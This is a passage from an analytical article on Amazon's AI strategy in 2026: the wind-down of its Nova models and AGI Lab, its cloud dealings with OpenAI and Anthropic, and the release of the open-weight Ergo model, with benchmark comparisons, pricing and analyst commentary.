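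Amazon's models weren't popular. *Amazon's bet that AI benchmarks don't matter*, a column from December 2025, reported that the flagship Nova model had recently ranked 79th on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Amazon was playing down such rankings at the time. On July 30, The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* pointed out that the Nova models were also expensive to run for what customers got out of them.

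Amazon was having far more success supplying computing to other AI developers. By July, OpenAI had committed to buying $138 billion of computing from AWS, up from the $38 billion agreed in 2025, and Anthropic had committed to more than $100 billion. Amazon had also become one of the largest investors in both companies, and The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* put its possible total investment in the two at over $100 billion. Some of that money may return to Amazon as payment for computing, and Amazon also gains if either company becomes more valuable.

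Amazon could do very well without ever having the best model, because AWS also makes money when customers choose another company's model through its fast-growing Bedrock service. Bedrock had more than 300,000 active customers by December 2026, and their spending had grown more than tenfold since the start of the year, according to Amazon figures reported by 金 (2026) in *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了* on the Chinese site QbitAI.

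Closing the lab is weak evidence that Amazon had stopped trying to build human-level AI. The lab had not built Amazon's base models. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), the technical report on the first generation, names the whole AGI organization as its author, and the lab later adapted one of the organization's models to use a browser. The lab's founding announcement also had not made human-level AI its goal. Amazon could have closed the lab and still been working as hard as before on its main model.

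The job cuts in the rest of the organization are better evidence of a retreat, but it is hard to judge how much better because Amazon has not published how many people it cut or how many it moved to FMR.

Relying on other companies' models wasn't new in 2026 either. When Amazon introduced Nova in December 2024, Jassy said that its own developers used Claude and models from Meta and Mistral as well as Amazon's. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying he had learned that "there is never going to be one tool to rule the world". Amazon had always planned to sell a choice of models, with its own among the cheaper ones. That strategy doesn't require Amazon to have the best model, so its models can fall further behind competitors' without forcing it to change course.

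### Amazon's explanation

Amazon denied that it was retreating. The Next Web quoted a spokesperson as saying that building AI models was still among the company's top priorities and that Amazon changes its range of models as customers' needs change.

DeSantis had a reasonable argument for concentrating Amazon's researchers and computing power on fewer attempts at a leading model. Under Prasad, Amazon had spread both over text, image, video and speech models. Training a leading model takes months on a very large cluster, so a company that divides its chips among five models may end up with five mediocre ones. Luan had given much the same reason for leaving Adept, and in 2026 DeSantis used it to favor FMR.

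Amazon also had a defensive reason to keep building models. Google sells cloud computing and has a leading model, so a customer who comes for Gemini may move the rest of its business to Google's cloud. Anthropic and OpenAI can sell through other clouds as well. Without a decent model of its own, Amazon would have less bargaining power with either company.

In July, though, nobody could check Amazon's explanation. Companies that cut jobs almost always say they are focusing on their priorities, and Amazon would have said the same if it had been quietly giving up. Business Insider reported that Amazon aimed to present FMR's model at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, at the end of the year. A delay or a small, specialized model would have strengthened the critics' case.

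### Ergo, the new main model

DeSantis presented the model on schedule at re:Invent on December 1, under the name Ergo instead of Nova. FMR's announcement (Amazon, 2026) describes it as a model for software engineering and for agents that carry out long office tasks.

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but activates only 55 billion at a time, which makes it cheaper to run than its size suggests. It is also an open-weight model, so anyone who follows Amazon's usage policy can download its trained parameters, modify them and build Ergo into a product without paying for a license. Bedrock already offered more than 100 open-weight models, but Ergo was the first that Amazon had built from scratch, according to *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026).

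FMR compared Ergo with other open-weight models and with the leading closed models on twelve benchmarks. The table shows seven of them, and higher scores are better. Amazon built two of the seven, AI SWE and Ultra Long Horizon, from work in its businesses, and the other five are public. The strongest open-weight competitor was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Benchmark | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
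|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 72.6 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 70.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 84.4 |

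According to Gillin, DeSantis told the audience that Ergo nearly matched the newest closed models and was ahead of the best models from a few months earlier. The second claim is well supported, since Ergo beat OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, on all twelve benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on eleven.

The first claim is true only of some tasks. On DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, Ergo scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The AutomationBench-AA scores come from an independent leaderboard, so Amazon's choice of test conditions can't explain that result. But Ergo trailed Opus 5.5 on the other ten benchmarks and Fable 5.2 on eleven of the twelve, often by a lot. Fable 5.2 scored more than three times as high as Ergo on Ultra Long Horizon, which is a serious weakness because Amazon built Ergo for long tasks.

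Amazon's claim to lead the open-weight models also depends heavily on its own tests. Ergo beat Kimi on all three of them but on only one of the nine public benchmarks. Amazon argues that its private tests are the most objective because it kept their data out of training, whereas developers may have tuned their models to do well on public ones. That may be right, but tests made from Amazon's own work could also favor a model from a team that knows that work, and nobody outside Amazon can check them. Still, Amazon didn't choose the tests to make Ergo look close to the closed models, since Ergo did worse against those models on the private tests than on DeepSWE.

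On December 4, EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reported that Ergo ranked first among American open-weight models on the Agent Arena Index, an outside ranking, but fourth among all open-weight models and 32nd overall. It led the next American open-weight model, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small, by only four points, and Inkling 2 Small, the smaller of the two, was stronger in general chat.

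Ergo's main strengths are speed and price. On AI SWE, it averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi. It normally produces more than 400 tokens per second on Bedrock, and it reaches 2,200 on a new system that pairs Amazon's Trainium3 chip with a second chip for generating text. An agent may write a lot of text and code before it finishes a job, so this speed could save customers a lot of waiting. AWS charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens.

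### How the two explanations hold up

Ergo shows that The Next Web was wrong to conclude in July that Amazon had stopped trying to build a top model itself. Amazon trained a model with over a trillion parameters and publicly compared it with the best ones available. It had said it would do this, and did so roughly when reporters had expected.

The critics were right that Amazon now competes mainly as a cloud company. In *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026), the Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri said that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". He pointed out that Amazon often makes its own version of something it already sells for others. In this case, Ergo gives customers an American alternative to the popular Chinese open-weight models, which AWS also offers. Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy thought Amazon had decided to compete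 on cost and efficiency.

Giving the model away fits this strategy. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money when people pay to use their models, so publishing the parameters would hurt them. Amazon can earn money by selling computing power instead. Customers may run Ergo on their own hardware, but those who want the highest speed need Amazon's chips. A good free model also puts pressure on other developers' prices, and a company that earns most of its AI revenue from infrastructure has less to lose if those prices fall.

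Amazon didn't reduce its dependence on OpenAI in the meantime. At the same conference, AWS announced that it would offer OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on Bedrock (クラウド Watch, *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表*, 2026). *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) included both OpenAI and the new open-weight model among the week's main launches. Jassy had described this approach of selling the two side by side in 2024.

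Amazon's explanation was mostly accurate, but "focus" made the change sound more ambitious than it was. Amazon gave up several models and put its resources into one that is fast, cheap and about a generation behind the best on hard tasks. It may still want to catch up, and the model is a decent first effort from a reorganized team. But staying behind would hurt Amazon less than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic.

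### Why this meant closing the AGI Lab

Neither explanation includes much about the lab itself. If Amazon wanted its main model to be good at agent work, experienced agent researchers should have been useful. Amazon has never publicly explained why it closed this particular group.

Amazon plausibly closed the lab to free up computing power. The lab's method required huge numbers of practice attempts, and the same chips could have been training Ergo, though how much computing power the lab used is not public. Salaries were almost certainly not the reason. Even if the lab's 80 people had cost $1 million a year each, the total of $80 million would have been less than 0.04% of the $220 billion that Amazon expected to spend on data centers and other capital projects in 2026.

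Amazon most likely closed the lab because it had become a second team doing much the same work as FMR. Abbeel's team was training a model to plan, use tools, check its results and finish long jobs without help, which covers much of what Luan and Abbeel had wanted the lab to work on in 2024. Once the main model could do this, the lab's separate research was harder to justify. General models from other companies had also become good at using computers, and Bedrock customers could choose one of those instead.

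This explanation is incomplete, though, because FMR has not shown that Ergo can replace a browser agent. FMR concentrated on code, command-line work and office tasks, and none of the twelve benchmarks in the Ergo announcement is an established test of operating websites or desktop software from the screen, such as OSWorld or REAL Bench. Amazon may have decided that agents would increasingly work through code and direct connections between programs, so that clicking through web pages would matter less. It may also have expected to add browser skills to Ergo later, or been willing to leave that work to Nova Act and its partners' models.

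Amazon was also spending more on getting agents into use. GeekWire mentioned a $1 billion AWS program that sends engineers to work inside companies building agents. Two Nova Act customers, Amazon Leo and Sola, had to build their own software before they could depend on the agent, and the program addresses that problem. It may help the next such customer more than another research paper from the lab would have, but it doesn't improve the agent itself.
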